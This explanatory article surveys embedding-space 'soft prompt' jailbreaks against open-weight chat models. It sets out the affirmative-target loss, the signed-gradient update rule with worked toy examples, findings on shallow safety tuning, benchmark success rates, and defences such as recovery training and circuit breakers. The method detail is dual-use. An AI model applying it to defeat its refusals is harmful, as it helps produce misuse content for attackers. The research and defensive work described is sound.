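# Adversarial optimization of input token embeddings to jailbreak chat models

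## How a chat model reads text, and what access to its weights allows

An embedding-space attack, also called a soft prompt attack, gets a chat model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Meta's Llama 2-Chat, is a large language model (a neural network that continues text) trained further to hold a conversation. The model first converts each piece of the user's text into a list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the model can supply their own numbers instead of text for part of the input, and adjust them step by step until the model begins to comply. Researchers count this as a jailbreak, the general name for inputs that get past a model's refusals. Most jailbreaks are written text, but this one supplies numbers directly, which explains both its strength and the limits on who can use it.

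### From a sentence to a probability

Take the unfinished sentence "The soup is too". A program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed list, and looks up each token's number on that list. Real lists have many thousands of entries, but suppose this one had six. The model stores one row of numbers for every entry, and the rows together form its embedding table:

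| Number | Token | Row in the embedding table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0.1, 0.4, −0.3 |
| 2 | soup | 0.2, −0.5, 0.9 |
| 3 | is | −0.6, 0.1, 0.2 |
| 4 | too | 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 |
| 5 | hot | 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 |
| 6 | salty | 0.4, −0.4, 0.6 |

A token's row is its embedding vector. The sentence becomes rows 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, twelve numbers in all. Training sets these numbers along with the model's other weights, and tokens with similar uses tend to get similar rows, as "hot" and "salty" do here.

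The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position using information from the positions before it, so the vector for "too" comes to depend on "soup". After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token on the list, for example 0.60 for "salty", 0.30 for "hot", and 0.10 shared among the other four. A program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. It repeats these steps many times to produce a whole answer.

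Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write the model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next one, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). This standard notation omits the detail that matters most here, which is that the model's layers take vectors as input. After looking up each token's vector in the embedding table, the model no longer uses the token numbers, and its layers work equally well on vectors from another source.

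### Chat templates, system prompts and safety tuning

A chat model also continues text, but the software around it first inserts the user's message into a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. The model then continues from the start of its own turn. The template also has room at the front for a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever runs the service. Llama 2's default system prompt, which appears in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), opens with "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and then rules out harmful, unethical or illegal content. Zou and colleagues point out that users ordinarily control only the words inside their own turn. People who run the model on their own machine control the whole template and can rewrite or delete the system prompt.

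Deleting the system prompt does not remove the refusals, because safety tuning has trained them into the weights. *Llama 2* (2023) describes three techniques that Meta used. The first was to train the model on adversarial prompts paired with safe answers. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns to score answers as human raters would and the chat model learns to produce answers that score well. Meta built a separate scoring model for safety. The third, context distillation, trains the model to behave as if a safety instruction were in its prompt. The researchers put such an instruction in front of a request, recorded the safer answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction.

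The system prompt provides some protection. According to *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Meta ran all the evaluations in the Llama 2 paper with a safety prompt because it improved the results, and later released that prompt as the default. An attack on Llama 2 without any system prompt therefore faces a somewhat weaker defence than the one Meta measured.

Safety tuning shifts a model's probabilities so that, for a harmful request, the first words of a refusal become very likely and the first words of an answer very unlikely. The weights may still hold what the answer would need. Zou and colleagues describe current methods as an after-the-fact repair of models already capable of generating harmful content. The embedding-space attack tries to undo this repair by changing the input so that an agreeing opening such as "Sure, here is" becomes likely again.

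Developers also place defences outside the model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model-level defences, which alter the model, from system-level defences, chiefly filters on inputs and outputs, and describes filtering as the most widely used defence in production. These filters run on the provider's servers and are not part of the weights, so a person who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are publicly available, has only the safety tuning to get past.

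### Gradients, and inputs that no text can produce

An attacker can use a gradient to find which changes to the input help. In the soup example, the attacker wants to make "hot" more likely. Its probability is 0.30, which has a natural logarithm of about −1.20. Now raise the first number in the vector for "soup" from 0.20 to 0.21 and run the model again. If the logarithm rises to −1.18, it has gone up by 0.02 for a nudge of 0.01, a slope of 2. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for every number in the input. If it is (2.0, −0.5, 0.0) for "soup", the attacker would raise the first number, lower the second, and leave the third alone for now. An algorithm called backpropagation computes every slope in a single backward pass through the layers, without nudging each number separately. This takes roughly as much computation as another few runs of the model.

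Developers use the same algorithm in training to compute slopes with respect to the weights, and then use those slopes to change the weights. An embedding-space attack keeps the weights frozen and uses the slopes with respect to the input vectors.

Someone who can only type text cannot raise the first number a little, because typing selects whole rows of the table, and no row has the value (0.21, −0.5, 0.9). With six tokens and four positions, text can produce 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 different inputs, none of them close to another. A real model has vastly more possible text inputs, but they are just as isolated. Zou and colleagues attribute the earlier failures of automatic attacks on language models to this discreteness, which limits the attacker's options and makes the search hard. Their own method, GCG, also uses gradients, but only to shortlist real tokens to try.

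A person running the model can give the first layer any twelve numbers. For example, the model can process the point halfway between "hot" and "salty", (0.45, −0.3, 0.5), although no word corresponds to it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) confirms that its optimized vectors match no words, so the attack does not produce a text string. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reports that replacing each optimized vector with the nearest row of the embedding table produced text that did not work as an attack.

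### What the attacker must have

The attack therefore needs a way to feed vectors directly into the model's first layer, and gradients of the output with respect to those vectors. An open-weight model gives both to anyone with suitable hardware. A web page or programming interface that accepts only text gives neither, because the provider's software performs the table lookup and the provider keeps the weights needed to compute gradients. Some interfaces report the probabilities of output tokens. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark and leaderboard for jailbreaks, labels attacks that rely on these probabilities as needing "logprob access", which sits between black-box access (text in, text out) and white-box access (the full model). An attacker with only logprob access can still input only text. A company can run the attack in-house on its own closed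 model.

GCG also needs white-box access while it searches, but it produces text that the attacker can paste into someone else's chatbot. An embedding-space attack produces numbers that only someone running the model can use.

Those numbers are also specific to one model. Each model learns its own embedding table, so the seventh number in a vector has no meaning that two separately trained models share, and the vectors may not even have the same length. Schwinn and colleagues give this as a reason why the attack cannot transfer directly from one model to another. GCG's gradients have one entry for each token on the list, so when two models share a tokenizer, Zou and colleagues can add the gradients together and search for a text that works on both. They note that this is not possible for attacks that optimize in embedding space. The argument is weakest for a model and a fine-tuned copy of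 it, since both start with the same table.

Someone with full access to the weights could also retrain the model until it stops refusing. The case for the embedding attack therefore depends on its advantages over retraining as much as over text jailbreaks.

### Prompt tuning, the forerunner

The technique began as a way to adapt a model to useful tasks by training very few parameters. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze all the weights of T5, a family of Google language models. They placed a short run of extra vectors, which they called a soft prompt, before the embedded input and adjusted only those vectors by gradient descent to make the right answers to a task more likely. They describe ordinary prompt writing as selecting from a fixed vocabulary of frozen embeddings, a restriction that prompt tuning removes. For the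 largest T5 model, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 parameters (4,096 per vector), compared with 11 billion in the model itself.

On SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English language understanding, prompt tuning caught up with retraining the whole model as models grew, and the two were level at 11 billion parameters. Even a single tuned vector gave strong results at that size. A very small continuous input can strongly change a frozen model's behaviour, whether for a benign purpose or in an attack on a chat model that uses only a handful of vectors.

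Lester and colleagues also tried to interpret the vectors they had trained. The vocabulary tokens closest to each vector were often related words, such as several forms of "technology", but the sequence of vectors made little sense as an instruction.

In October 2023 Schwinn and colleagues used the same step to attack refusals. Researchers had perturbed word vectors before, mostly in older models such as BERT and mostly as an aid to training. Few had tried it on chat models, because the field was concentrating on attacks that could reach closed products through a text interface. Schwinn and colleagues argued that much harm doesn't require a closed product, since someone can spread misinformation or run a network of troll accounts with an open model at home. They presented the attack as a threat specific to open models, and their 2024 paper added that researchers can also use it to find out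 what information a model still contains behind its refusals.

### The three sets of test requests

To measure how well a jailbreak works, researchers need a list of requests that a safety-tuned model should refuse. Most results on embedding-space attacks are based on three such lists.

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, has two parts. One consists of 500 harmful strings, which the attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly. The other, which matters more here, consists of "harmful behaviors", which are short instructions on themes that include misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and dangerous or illegal advice. The attacker succeeds if the model makes any real attempt to comply. The GCG paper also gives the number of behaviors as 500, but the released file has 520 according to *SEMA* (2026), a paper on multi-turn jailbreaks. The February 2024 preprint of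 *Soft Prompt Threats*, by Schwinn and colleagues, supports the larger number, since it gives a quarter of the set as 130.

HarmBench is broader, with 510 behaviours in seven subject categories, including cybercrime, chemical or biological weapons, harassment and copyright violation. Mazeika and colleagues summarised the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI and wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms. An image accompanies 110 of the behaviours, a passage of background text accompanies 100, and another 100 ask for copyrighted material. The remaining 200 are "standard" behaviours, which are plain one-line requests modelled on AdvBench and similar lists. Many of the 510 requests ask for things that are hard to find with a search engine, but the researchers did not require this of every request.

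JailbreakBench is the smallest of these benchmarks. Chao and colleagues chose 100 misuse requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic so that a model that refuses everything isn't mistaken for a safe one. They say many existing lists contain duplicates and requests that no text could fulfil, and they checked their own for both. Duplicates matter most when an attacker optimizes on some requests and tests on the rest, because near-copies in the test set make the attack look more general than it is.

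JailbreakBench takes 18 of its 100 requests from AdvBench and another 27 from HarmBench and the competition that preceded it, so agreement between the three benchmarks is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent tests would be. One request changes the success rate by one percentage point on JailbreakBench, half a point on HarmBench's standard set and about a fifth of a point on AdvBench. The preprint of *Soft Prompt Threats* uses AdvBench's behaviours and the conference version uses HarmBench's standard ones, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

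## The target: making an agreeing first sentence likely

In embedding-space attacks, the attacker chooses an agreeing opening in advance, called the affirmative target, and adjusts the input vectors until the model is likely to begin its answer with it. This likelihood is easier to compute than a measure of whether the model complies, because the attacker can judge whether an answer is harmful only after the model has written it. A written answer is also a string of separate tokens, so a tiny change to the input vectors usually leaves it unchanged, which gives the optimizer no gradient to follow.

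### The loss, with numbers

Suppose a developer has trained a chat model to refuse all questions about soup, and an attacker wants a recipe. The attacker gives the model a single input containing the request, the adversarial vectors and the target text "Sure, here is a recipe for soup". The model predicts each token using only the input before it, so a single run gives a probability for every target token. Each probability is conditional on the model having already written the earlier part of the target.

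The cross-entropy loss combines them into one number, the average negative log-probability. For target tokens y₁, …, yₘ it is

L = −(1/m) × [ln p(y₁ | request, vectors) + ln p(y₂ | request, vectors, y₁) + … + ln p(yₘ | request, vectors, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

A loss of zero means the model is certain to produce the target. Here are invented values for the first three tokens:

| | "Sure" | "," | "here" | Loss | Chance of all three |
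|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.51 | 0.05% |
| After the attack | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 60% |

In the first row, the logarithms are −6.91, −0.51 and −0.11. Their sum is about −7.52, and dividing by three and reversing the sign gives 2.51. The probability of the whole opening is 0.001 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.00054. "Sure" accounts for 6.91 of the 7.52, so most of the early gains come from raising that token's probability. After "Sure,", the model already gives "here" a high probability.

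The attack lowers the loss by moving the embedding vectors in small signed gradient steps. The loss L is an average over the m target tokens, so the chance of sampling the whole opening is e^(−m × L). A loss of 0.17 therefore gives 60% for three tokens but only about 18% for ten. The result also depends on how the program picks tokens. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.4 and "I", the start of a refusal, has 0.5, random sampling produces "Sure" 40% of the time, while greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, never does.

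### Instruction, target and continuation

Schwinn and colleagues (2024) divide each exchange into an instruction (the request), a target (the agreeing opening) and a goal (the continuation, where the harmful content would appear). The optimizer uses only the instruction and the target, so its input in the soup example doesn't include a recipe.

The same paper applies this rule to "unlearned" models, which developers have trained to forget certain facts. For one model, GPT-4 wrote openings that agreed to answer questions about Harry Potter without containing the answers, and the researchers checked them by hand. For TOFU, a forgetting test based on fictitious content, the target was "Sure, the answer is". Any correct detail that follows must come from the model's weights, because the attacker did not supply it.

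The attack therefore depends on the model continuing with a harmful answer after the opening. Ignoring harmful answers that begin some other way, the chance of a harmful answer is the chance of the opening multiplied by the chance that a harmful continuation follows it. The loss measures only the chance of the opening. If that chance is 60%, the attack succeeds 54% of the time when a harmful continuation follows nine times in ten, but only 6% of the time when one follows one time in ten. The loss is the same in both cases.

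### Why the rest of the answer tends to follow

Schwinn and colleagues (2023) suggested that the attack works because a model that has started an affirmative response tends to stay in that "mode". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed evidence for this. It argues that safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and has little effect on later ones.

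Researchers tested models on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The researchers then tested the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety tuning, and inserted "I apologize, but I cannot" at the start of its answers. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma 7B base model, the same words reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that people who apologize and decline don't usually go on to help, so safety tuning can achieve a great deal just by making those first words likely.

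To test whether developers' safety tuning had worked this way, Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to the same instructions from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran the tuned and base versions of each model over these answers and used KL divergence to measure how much their next-token probabilities differed at each position. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones.

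They attribute this to how models are trained. People who write example answers have no reason to write a harmful beginning followed by a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model produces, so once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, there is almost never a harmful beginning to penalize. In the extreme case, a model could give the first harmful token a probability of zero and still be certain to finish the harmful answer if that token appeared.

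Next, the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. They also fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2-Chat on 256 "recovery" examples, in which a harmful answer starts and then breaks off into a refusal, along with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. The table gives the share of answers that the judge considered harmful:

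| Harmful tokens supplied | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| After recovery training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Five tokens were enough for most of the effect. Supplying an opening makes a harmful answer much more likely but does not guarantee one, since even with forty tokens supplied, 43% of Llama 2-Chat's answers were not harmful.

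Recovery training also reduced the success rate of GCG, a text-suffix search that uses the same kind of target, from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 18.4% on the researchers' own list. This supports shallow safety tuning as an explanation, since GCG works by producing a bad start and the training taught the model to recover from one. Some GCG attacks still succeeded, so shallow safety tuning does not account for all of them. Qi and colleagues did not test the retrained model against optimized vectors.

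In a separate experiment that changed the model's weights, fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The largest changes were in the first few output tokens. When the researchers penalized changes strongly at the first five positions and weakly at later ones, the rate after the full fine-tuning attack was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

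Later work suggests that models retain some ability to recognize harm further into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the chat template's marker for the start of the model's turn into the middle of an answer and reading the model's internal state at that marker. A linear classifier could use this state to separate harmful from harmless content, and the separation improved as the answer grew longer. The signal was much weaker at the tokens of the answer itself. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even though its internal state contains information that would identify the answer as harmful.

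Other researchers have tried to extend the effect of training deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It measures how strongly each method suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Averaged over three models, suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. The standard method still has some effect at those positions, so "shallow" safety tuning is concentrated in the first few words but not limited to them. The staged method also made the models more resistant to prefilling.

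### When a real answer does not follow

The clearest evidence against relying on the opening comes from Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*. They ran 800 GCG attacks on four models with 50 requests selected from AdvBench, and labelled the answers by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. Only about one attack in ten met that standard, but the failures differed from model to model. These are the rates from their main comparison, which used an automatic judge and a 20-token suffix:

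| Model | Success | Refused outright | Incomplete | Off topic, vague or unrealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

Gemma 2 almost never refused outright. It often produced the agreeing opening and then avoided the request. Some answers ended right after the opening sentence. In one answer, the model interpreted the verb "plant" in the gardening sense and gave advice about choosing and watering seeds.

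Attacks that reached a lower loss were refused outright less often, but other failures increased and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. To check whether weak optimization was the cause, Zhu and colleagues wrote "Sure, here is" and the request at the start of the model's answer, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. Outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG.

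That last test matters for embedding-space attacks because it removes the difficulty of searching through text. An attacker who can adjust vectors freely may get the model to produce the opening more easily than GCG can, but that doesn't make the opening more useful. However, the vectors stay in the input while the model writes the rest of its answer, so they may affect it in ways that prefilling cannot. For Llama 2, Schwinn and colleagues found that a lower loss went with more toxic answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues' results might suggest the opposite. The two groups used different attacks and measured different things, and a toxicity score does not measure whether an answer is complete.

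Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give a similar example. With a GCG suffix, Gemma 1.1 7B had a better than 60% chance of starting with the target, but it then completed its answer harmlessly. They also saw a model refuse in its first sentences and then provide the answer anyway. An agreeing opening is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a harmful answer.

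The text after the opening can also break down. In their 2023 paper, Schwinn and colleagues noted that the model sometimes strayed from the target and began repeating the same harmful phrase. In their 2024 tests on the model trained to forget Harry Potter, the attack recovered fewer correct answers when it used more optimized vectors, falling from 25.5% of the questions with one vector per question to 21.8% with five and 20% with twenty. They suggest that extra vectors make it easier to overfit, meaning that the attack gets better at producing the target but worse at producing a useful answer. Larger changes to the vectors also went with less natural text and fewer correct answers.

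### Choosing a better opening

One remedy is to keep the cross-entropy loss but use the opening of an actual harmful answer as the target. Zhu and colleagues collected answers from "uncensored" models, which are retrained not to refuse, and cut them off at various lengths to get candidate openings. They scored each opening by how often, over 25 attempts, the attacked model continued it into a complete, on-topic answer, and by how likely the model was to write it before any optimization. Longer openings tended to do better on the first measure and worse on the second, so the method balances the two.

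GCG's success rate with a 40-token suffix rose from 16.4% to 69.7% on Llama 3 and from 9.5% to 51.0% on Gemma 2. The judge used to score these attacks was also used in choosing the openings, which could have inflated the gains, but success also improved when measured with three other judges.

The size of the gain on Llama 3 is partly due to a mismatch in wording. The model usually begins with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", and just changing the target from "Sure, here" to "Here" lowered the loss and raised the success rate. This mismatch should matter less for an attack that optimizes embedding vectors, which can make unusual words likely more easily than a text suffix can. A well-chosen opening would still help by leading to better continuations.

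Unlike the standard target, this approach needs a source of harmful answers, or at least of their first words. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers trained newer models to correct themselves after familiar openings such as "Sure, here is", and found that this training did not carry over to unfamiliar openings.

### Objectives without a fixed opening

Geisler and colleagues drop the fixed target and try to maximize the probability that a judge will call the answer harmful. At each step, the attack collects up to four answers, including ones the model has just generated, and a judge model gives each a score between 0 and 1. The attack weights each answer by its score minus the average score of the others. If three answers score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45, so the attack makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. This method, REINFORCE,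 comes from reinforcement learning, but here it changes only the input, not the model's weights. The usual affirmative target is the special case in which the only answer considered is "Sure, here is …", with a score fixed at 1.

On HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours, the change raised GCG's success from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. It raised success on Llama 2 only from 17% to 22% with PGD, an attack that relaxes tokens into continuous values and then converts them back to text. In one run on Llama 3, the loss on the affirmative target fell at first, then rose again after the model's most likely answer had become harmful. The attack had found a way to get a harmful answer without the affirmative opening.

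The fixed affirmative target can make a defence look stronger than it is. Against a version of Llama 3 trained with circuit breaking, a defence against such attacks, GCG with this target succeeded on 2% of requests, while the judge-based objective succeeded on 23%. When the researchers started the judge-based attack from harmful answers already obtained from ordinary Llama 3, it succeeded on 50% of the requests that had such answers.

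*NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed target text with a safety classifier, such as Llama Guard. The attack first alters a numerical representation of the model's current answer until the classifier rates it unsafe, while keeping it close in meaning to the original. This altered answer becomes the target, and the attack adjusts the suffix to move the model's output towards it. It then repeats both steps, deriving a new target from the model's latest output each time. The paper reports an average success rate of 96.8% on AdvBench after 100 iterations.

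Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, also update the target during the attack. Each round samples several answers from the model and picks the one that best combines harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and the absence of a refusal. That answer becomes the target for the ordinary cross-entropy loss. They report 100% success against 40 open-weight models on 100 AdvBench requests. However, they measure success by almost the same criteria that the attack uses to choose its targets, so an independent judge might give a lower figure.

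All these alternatives were developed for attacks that produce a text prompt. Schwinn and colleagues listed better loss functions for embedding-space attacks as future work, and their published success rates come from attacks that use the fixed affirmative target.

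## The search: signed gradient steps on the prompt vectors

After choosing a target opening, the attacker searches for adversarial vectors that make the loss small. Each iteration of the search changes the vectors slightly. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues needed 8.8 iterations on average to make Llama 2-Chat begin with the target, and their 2024 paper gives an average of nine.

### One iteration

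Before starting, the program looks up the embedding vectors of the request, the chat template around it and the target text, and gives the adversarial vectors some initial values. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. The program joins all these vectors into one sequence and runs it through the model's layers. This is the forward pass.
2. It reads off the probability of each target token and averages the negative logarithms into the loss.
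3. It runs backpropagation from the loss back through the layers to the input. This backward pass gives one slope for every number in the adversarial vectors.
4. It moves every one of those numbers by the same small amount, in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights, the request and the target stay as they were.
5. It checks whether to stop.

The quickest check uses the probabilities from the forward pass. If every target token is the most likely token at its position, greedy decoding will produce the whole target. Checking for a harmful answer takes much longer than one iteration, because the model has to generate more text and a judge has to assess it. In their 2024 preprint, Schwinn and colleagues ran 200 iterations for each harmful request. At every tenth iteration, they had the model generate 100 tokens after the target and evaluated the result. The number of checks affects the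 reported success rate, as the next section explains.

### The update rule

The 2024 papers give step 4 as a formula. With v for the adversarial vectors, it is

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − α · sign(∇L(F(e ∥ vₜ), y))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| vₜ | The adversarial vectors after t iterations |
| e | The embedding vectors of the request, which do not change |
| ∥ | Joins two runs of vectors end to end |
| F | The model, with its weights frozen, which turns input vectors into predictions |
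| y | The target tokens |
| L | The cross-entropy loss between the predictions and the target |
| ∇ | The gradient, here the slopes of L with respect to the numbers in vₜ |
| sign | Replaces each slope with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero |
| α | The step size, 0.001 in all the 2024 experiments |

A positive slope means that raising the number would raise the loss, so the minus sign lowers that number and raises any number with a negative slope.

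The 2023 paper prints a plus sign where this formula has a minus, although it describes the aim as minimizing the same cross-entropy loss. Following the printed version literally would make the target less likely at each step. The plus sign is probably left over from another way of writing the rule. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the 2023 paper, also uses a plus sign, but in front of the gradient of the target's log-probability. Cross-entropy is the negative of that log-probability, averaged over the tokens, so maximizing the log-probability is the same as minimizing the cross-entropy.

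### Two steps by hand

Take the chat model that refuses all questions about soup, and suppose its answer to a request for a recipe can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The attacker appends one adversarial vector with two numbers, a and b, and uses "Sure" as the target. Suppose the model's layers reduce to a single score

s = 10ab − 2

which the model converts into the probability of "Sure" as p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The −2 is the effect of the request, which on its own would leave "Sure" at 12%. The loss is −ln p. Its slopes are −(1 − p) × 10b for a and −(1 − p) × 10a for b. A real model has no formula this short, but backpropagation would return the same two slopes.

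The vector starts at (0.3, −0.1), the toy model's embedding for an exclamation mark. The step size is 0.2, far larger than in a real attack, so that a few steps are enough.

| | a | b | Chance of "Sure" | Loss | Slope for a | Slope for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | −0.1 | 9.1% | 2.40 | 0.91 | −2.73 |
| After step 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 13.0% | 2.04 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| After step 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 25.0% | 1.39 | −2.25 | −2.25 |

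At the start, s is 10 × 0.3 × (−0.1) − 2 = −2.3, which gives "Sure" a probability of 9.1%. The slope is positive for a and negative for b, so the step lowers a by 0.2 and raises b by 0.2. The slope for b is three times as steep, but both numbers move equally far because the rule uses only the slope's sign. With the plus sign of the 2023 paper, the vector would have moved to (0.5, −0.3), and the probability of "Sure" would have dropped to 2.9%.

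In the second step both slopes are negative, so both numbers rise to 0.3, which is where a began, and the probability reaches 25%. The first slope for a was correct only while b stayed at −0.1, but b changed in the same step. Real layers also multiply quantities that depend on different parts of the input, so the best direction for one number depends on the others, and the program must recompute the gradient in every iteration.

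A third step moves both numbers to 0.5 and raises the probability of "Sure" to 62%. Greedy decoding would now output "Sure", so the attacker could stop.

### Why the rule keeps only the sign

For a very small change to the vectors, the loss changes by about the sum of each number's slope times the distance that number moved. If no number may move farther than α, the loss falls most when every number moves the full α in the direction that lowers it, which is the signed update. Xhonneux and colleagues trace the method to a 2015 paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a neural network gets them wrong.

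Schwinn and colleagues had a more practical reason for using signed steps in 2023: to make the step independent of the size of the gradient. In ordinary gradient descent, each number moves by α times its slope. If the slopes are around 0.02 and α is 0.001, a number moves 0.00002 per iteration and needs fifty iterations to move as far as one signed step. The slopes also shrink as the attack gets closer to its goal. In the toy model they contain the factor 1 − p, so once "Sure" has a probability of 99%, this factor is a hundredth of its maximum.

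The 2023 attack still worked without taking the sign of the gradient, but it took roughly ten times as many iterations. A larger step size might have closed part of that gap. It is hard to find one that suits the model and the request, since a step that is too small wastes iterations and one that is too large overshoots.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated another group's test of the circuit breaking defence. The original test used plain gradient descent on the input vectors and succeeded on only 9.6% of requests against the defended Llama 3 8B and 15.7% against a defended Mistral 7B. Schwinn and Geisler found that this attack was very sensitive to the step size. They switched to signed steps with the same step size and changed the starting values of the vectors, and the success rates rose to 51.7% and 57.2%. Because they made both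 changes together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the increase.

For their 2024 preprint, Schwinn and colleagues compared five optimizers:

- Regular gradient descent moves each number in proportion to its slope.
- Scaled gradient descent first divides the whole gradient by its length, so that every update covers the same total distance but steep slopes still count for more.
- Momentum adds part of the previous update to the current one, which smooths out changes of direction.
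- Adam, the usual choice for training neural networks, also keeps a running average of past gradients and adjusts the step for each number according to how large its recent slopes have been.
- Signed gradient descent is the rule above.

They found signed gradient descent the most stable method and used it for all their experiments. The conference version of the paper repeats this finding but lists only four methods, omitting Adam. Neither version gives success rates for the other methods, so a reader can't tell how much worse they were.

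Under the signed rule, a number whose slope is almost zero moves just as far as one with a steep slope, although moving it barely helps. The vectors therefore travel farther from their starting point than necessary, and in the tests on the model trained to forget Harry Potter, larger changes were associated with worse answers.

### All the vectors at once, with no limit on the change

GCG changes one token of its suffix per iteration, while the embedding-space attack changes every number in every adversarial vector. Schwinn and colleagues called this simultaneous update naive in 2023, because a language model processes its input in order and later positions depend on earlier ones. The program computes each slope as if all the other numbers stayed fixed, as it did for a in the toy model. The attack still worked, because real steps are much smaller than the toy's and the other numbers hardly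 change before the program computes the next gradient.

The attack also puts no limit on how far the vectors may move. Attacks on image classifiers usually set one, because the altered picture should still look normal. After each update, a projection step pulls any change that is too large back to the limit. The 2023 attack omits this step because nobody looks at the input vectors, and because Schwinn and colleagues wanted to know the worst output the model could produce. Researchers working on defences do limit the change, in order to train models against it.

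### Altering the request or adding to it

The update rule changed in another way between 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 formula, the input to the model is e + v, where e is a list of vectors already in the prompt and v is a list of small changes to them. These vectors could belong to a separate run of filler tokens, as in GCG, or to every token in the user's message. In the printed example, the attack alters the vectors for the words of the request itself.

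In the 2024 formula, the input is e ∥ v, where the request's own vectors e stay unchanged and the adversarial vectors v follow them inside the user's turn. For an eight-token request, the 2023 method could change the eight vectors without lengthening the prompt. The 2024 method with five adversarial vectors would keep those eight unchanged and give the model thirteen.

Schwinn and colleagues say they stopped altering the request because of the risk of overfitting, which could make the text worse. An attack that changes the request can lower the loss by damaging the part of the input that tells the model what to write about. In the soup example, the vector for "soup" might drift until the model writes "Sure, here is a recipe for soup" but follows it with something unrelated. If the request is unchanged, the model still has the exact question to answer. This explanation is plausible, but the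 2024 papers do not report a direct comparison of the two placements that would test it.

Easley and Farquhar (2026) still change the request itself. To test their defence in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, they run gradient descent on the vectors of each harmful request until the output is as close as possible to a chosen harmful answer. They intend this attack as an upper bound on what an attacker could do, so the extra freedom of changing the request is an advantage.

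Appending also lets the attacker choose the number of vectors, whereas altering every token of the request ties that number to the request's length. The 2024 preprint tried one, five and twenty vectors, with the same number for every request in a test. More vectors give the optimizer more values to adjust. For Llama 2, this raised the success rate of attacks on single requests, but it also makes overfitting easier.

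### The starting point

The preprint of *Soft Prompt Threats* found that the choice of starting values made little difference. After that, Schwinn and colleagues always started from the embeddings of a row of exclamation marks, a convention they took from GCG.

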